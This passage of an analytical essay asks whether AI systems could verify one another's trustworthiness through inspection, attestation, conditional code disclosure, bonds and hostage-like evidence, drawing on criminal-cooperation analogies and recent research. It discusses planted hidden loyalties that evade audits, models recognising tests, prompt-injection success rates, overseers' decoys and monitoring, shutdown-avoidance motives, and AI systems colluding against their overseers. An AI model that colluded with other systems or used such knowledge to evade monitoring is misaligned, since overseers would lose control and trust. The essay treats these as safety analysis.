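Inspection could in principle remove the villain's paradox. An inspector reading a short program can check how it treats partners separately from how it treats everyone else, so evidence that it deceives outsiders need not count against it as a partner.

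In a neural network, the inspector would have to find both dispositions in the weights, and current methods do this unreliably. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity retrieved secrets that the other model would not reveal when asked. But the researchers already knew what to ask about and used a single direct question about the secret, whereas a prospective partner may not know whether there is one.

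An inspector who has a copy of an AI system can also retrain it, which has no equivalent among criminals. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can expose hidden behaviours. The tester does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the examples need not closely resemble it. The experiments used controlled settings, and the method still needs to be compared with other kinds of audit.

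An inspector without access to the weights is in much the same position as a gang. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits based only on behaviour missed a planted loyalty to a politician when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. Tests of behaviour are also less reliable when a system recognises them as tests, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

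### The screening example with inspection

The earlier screening example had 1,000 candidates, of whom 100 were impostors. Suppose all the candidates are AI systems, and an inspection catches 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine candidates. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| Candidates | Genuine accepted | Impostors accepted | Impostors among those accepted |
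|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary impostors | 882 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 impostors, 20 of them built to pass | 882 | 14 | 1.6% |
| 100 impostors, all built to pass | 882 | 50 | 5.4% |
| 500 impostors, all built to pass | 490 | 250 | 34% |

The inspection in the first row leaves about the same share of impostors as the gang's two independent tests (0.5%), but it turns away only 2% of the genuine candidates, compared with 19% for the tests. The other rows assume that the inspection catches only half of the impostors built to pass it. This may not be too pessimistic, since the best tool in the trial by Sheshadri and colleagues found planted behaviours 58% of the time.

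If the impostors are ordinary, accepting everyone who passes is worthwhile as long as the damage from an impostor is less than about 176 times the gain from a genuine partner. If all the impostors are built to pass, that limit drops to about 18 times. The drop matters for a system that hands over control of a bank account, though one that exchanges small payments could ignore it.

The last row matters because someone who has built one successful AI impostor can copy it thousands of times, whereas a police force has to train each undercover officer separately. Inspectors should therefore not assume that impostors will remain one in ten. They could reject exact copies of a known impostor, but only after one of them had done something that exposed it.

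### Changes after the inspection

An inspection describes a system at one moment. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a model a hidden behaviour by training it on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. An owner could do something similar to a model the day after a partner inspected it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that somebody changes a partner for the worse. Even after a perfect inspection, the risk that the partner has been changed in this way would be about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. Fresh attestation before each deal would reveal whether the weights or instructions had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Partners who refused to deal with any altered system would also turn away systems with useful updates, and a full inspection after each update might cost more than the deal is worth.

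An AI system can also receive new instructions from material it reads while working, such as a web page with hidden commands. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for earlier technology. At those rates, about 2 in 1,000 attacks would succeed, down from about 38. An AI partner that handles thousands of documents from strangers could still follow someone else's instructions.

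A better offer is harder to guard against, because it can lead a system to break an agreement without any change to its weights. A system that keeps an agreement worth 10 may break it when someone offers 1,000, much as a leniency deal can lead a criminal who had been loyal for years to betray his partners. The inspector would have to predict how the system would respond to offers that nobody has made yet.

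Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, separates this problem from the problem of hidden information. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems with very broad abilities.) Suppose two countries agree to settle a dispute over a holy site by drawing lots. Even if each knows everything about the other's army and intentions, whoever loses the draw has no reason to give up the site. The countries also need a way to bind themselves to the result.

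Clifton suggests that two AI systems could bind themselves by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. If both had really handed over control, neither could then betray the other by changing its mind. Both would have to inspect the successor, but because they would design it together, they could try to make it easy to read. They would also have to check that neither had kept back money, computing power or copies of itself that it could use against the successor.

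### Who else is watching?

Two AI systems could inspect each other perfectly and still not know who else could read their conversation. Anom users had the same problem, even when they had good reason to trust each other.

OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. The monitoring runs outside the model, so another system could examine all of Astra's weights without detecting the monitoring. Attestation could cover more of the surrounding software, but someone might still record the messages after they left the attested machine.

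The apparent partner may also be a decoy that exists only to see what others will do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds realistic test environments, including one that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in this environment considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did with an earlier tool. A decoy could have ordinary weights, because it is a decoy only by virtue of the purpose of the people who run it. This helps human overseers, because a system looking for an accomplice cannot use inspection to rule out that its overseers supplied one.

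An AI system also has difficulty judging its surroundings. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, point out that a language model performs the same computation on an ordinary server as on secure hardware. It can learn where it is running only from information that people or programs give it.

In a test of how models use such evidence, each of ten models represented an inventor and answered an investor's questions about a secret invention. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

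| What the inventor's model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The conversation is not on secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is on secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is on secure hardware, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is on secure hardware, but the check failed | 0.09 |

A bare claim of security raised disclosure by 0.14, and a passed check added only 0.02 on average, but the effect of a passed check varied widely between models. Seven models revealed more after a passed check and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. All ten revealed less after a failed check.

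The models therefore recognised bad news but trusted an unsupported claim too much, as Anom's customers did. The attestation in the experiment was simulated, and a model may keep quiet for reasons other than doubts about security. The strongest current models are newer than these ten, so they may weigh the evidence better.

### The cost of opening up

A criminal can show a partner his court file without giving away his skills, but an owner who hands over a model's weights gives away a copy of the product. The partner could also search the copy for weaknesses, such as phrases that make it accept a bad price, and use them against the original.

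Inventors have long had a similar problem. An investor will not pay for an idea before hearing it, and may not pay afterward. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent to negotiate on secure hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea to the investor's agent. If they agree on a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes the whole conversation, which human negotiators would remember.

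The hardware suppliers could still steal the secret themselves. Stephenson and colleagues would divide the encryption key among several suppliers, so that a minimum number of them would have to collude. Suppose three suppliers must collude to steal an idea worth 30, and would take 10 each. If they have an even chance of getting caught, a fine above 10 each deters them. For an idea worth 3,000, the fine would have to exceed 1,000 each. The weights of a leading AI model may be worth far more than any fine a supplier could pay.

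A system can sometimes prove one fact about itself without revealing anything else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent certifying that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. This works for precisely defined claims, but nobody yet knows how to define loyalty in a neural network well enough to certify it this way.

### Disclosure on condition

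Even two systems that would both gain from opening up face the two embezzlers' problem of who discloses first. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) offers a solution in which each program reveals its secrets only if the other is committed to revealing its own and to using what it learns as agreed.

They illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to split a disputed territory but does not know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and Country 2 fights if its army is in fact strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Suppose Country 1 would gain 3 from a sneak attack on the weak point and lose 4 from an attack on the other place. If it had to guess,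 it would lose 0.5 on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it could attack and be sure to gain 3. Country 2 therefore refuses to admit the inspectors, and the countries may fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

With conditional disclosure, Country 2 reveals everything only if Country 1 has already bound itself to offer a fair split and not exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments let players reach any jointly possible outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. This includes every such outcome in which no player could gain without another losing. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information. An agreement therefore also had to leave them no incentive to lie about it, a condition that verified disclosure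 makes unnecessary.

As in earlier simulation-based programs, each program has a small probability, ε, of cooperating unconditionally, which here includes opening up. DiGiovanni and Clifton add a shared random signal, so two copies of the program open up together and neither has to go first. A cheat can exploit this slightly. If the largest payoff in the game is u, the most a player can expect to gain by submitting a different program is

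u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

With u at 100 and ε at 1%, that is about 2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge two remaining practical obstacles. A player has to prove that the code it shares governs its behaviour, which is the problem attestation addresses. Once it shares the code, the other player may also be able to read its secrets without revealing anything in return.

For the second obstacle, they suggest keeping the code for a system's strategy separate from its private information, so that it can show the code without revealing the information. This seems hard to do in a neural network, where nobody has written the two parts separately. They also suggest that each system put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies examine each other's full code and report back only what both sides' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

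The box solves the problem of going first, but both sides must trust whoever built it and be able to understand what they find inside. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that systems trained by different developers could recognise each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated in advance. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

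Systems can also commit too early. If two systems each commit, before knowing the other's demand, to accept no less than 60% of the gains, they will learn from inspection only that no deal is possible. Clifton suggests that they could prepare for this by also committing to bargain again whenever their first demands conflict.

### Could AI systems give hostages?

Inspection cannot rule out a later betrayal, so AI systems might still have a use for something like the compromising information that criminals exchange. It would deter them from betrayal only if somebody would punish them if the information came out, and the punishment mattered to them.

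For an AI system, the most likely punisher is its developer or owner, who could shut it down, retrain it or restrict what it may do. Whether this would deter the system depends on its goals. A system pursuing a goal over many months would have a reason to avoid a shutdown, which would make it less likely to achieve that goal. A system concerned only with its current task would lose nothing from a shutdown once the task was finished. Shutting down one copy might not deter a system whose other copies could carry on, but retraining the model would affect every copy made from it afterwards.

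A fine could be meaningful to an AI agent that controls money or computing power it needs for its work, although *The Agent Economy* (2026) claims that nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it in any meaningful way. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing resources and forfeit them if they broke a contract. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an agent post a bond before accepting high-stakes tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If the money belongs to the agent's owner, the bond gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent, even if the agent is indifferent to the loss.

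A bond is especially useful where agents can easily change their names. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat its customers, abandon its reputation and start again. For example, if the agent would gain 100 by cheating and lose 30 while it rebuilt its reputation, any bond above 70 would deter it. But Gatta and colleagues warn that a bond also makes honest work more expensive. If the owner could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, a bond of 80 costs 8 a year, and an honest agent that makes 5 a year would leave the market.

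These bonds would protect lawful deals, but two systems colluding against their overseers could not ask those overseers to enforce the agreement. Each system would instead need evidence of the other's misconduct that it could report to the other's developer.

Inspection could make such threats more credible. A purely selfish player in the venture game would not accept a loss to denounce a cheat. But if an AI system could show a partner that its code would always make it denounce a cheat, however much it lost by doing so, the partner would have to take the threat seriously. Clifton warns, however, that more credible commitments could also encourage systems to make more threats, and that the losses from carrying them out could outweigh the benefits.

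The evidence must also convince the developer. Digital text is easy to forge, so a developer might ignore an accusation from an unknown system unless trusted hardware had signed the record. If the developer already monitors everything a system does with its tools and catches most misconduct, the system's partners have little to threaten it with. Leniency toward systems that report their own misconduct would weaken the threat further.
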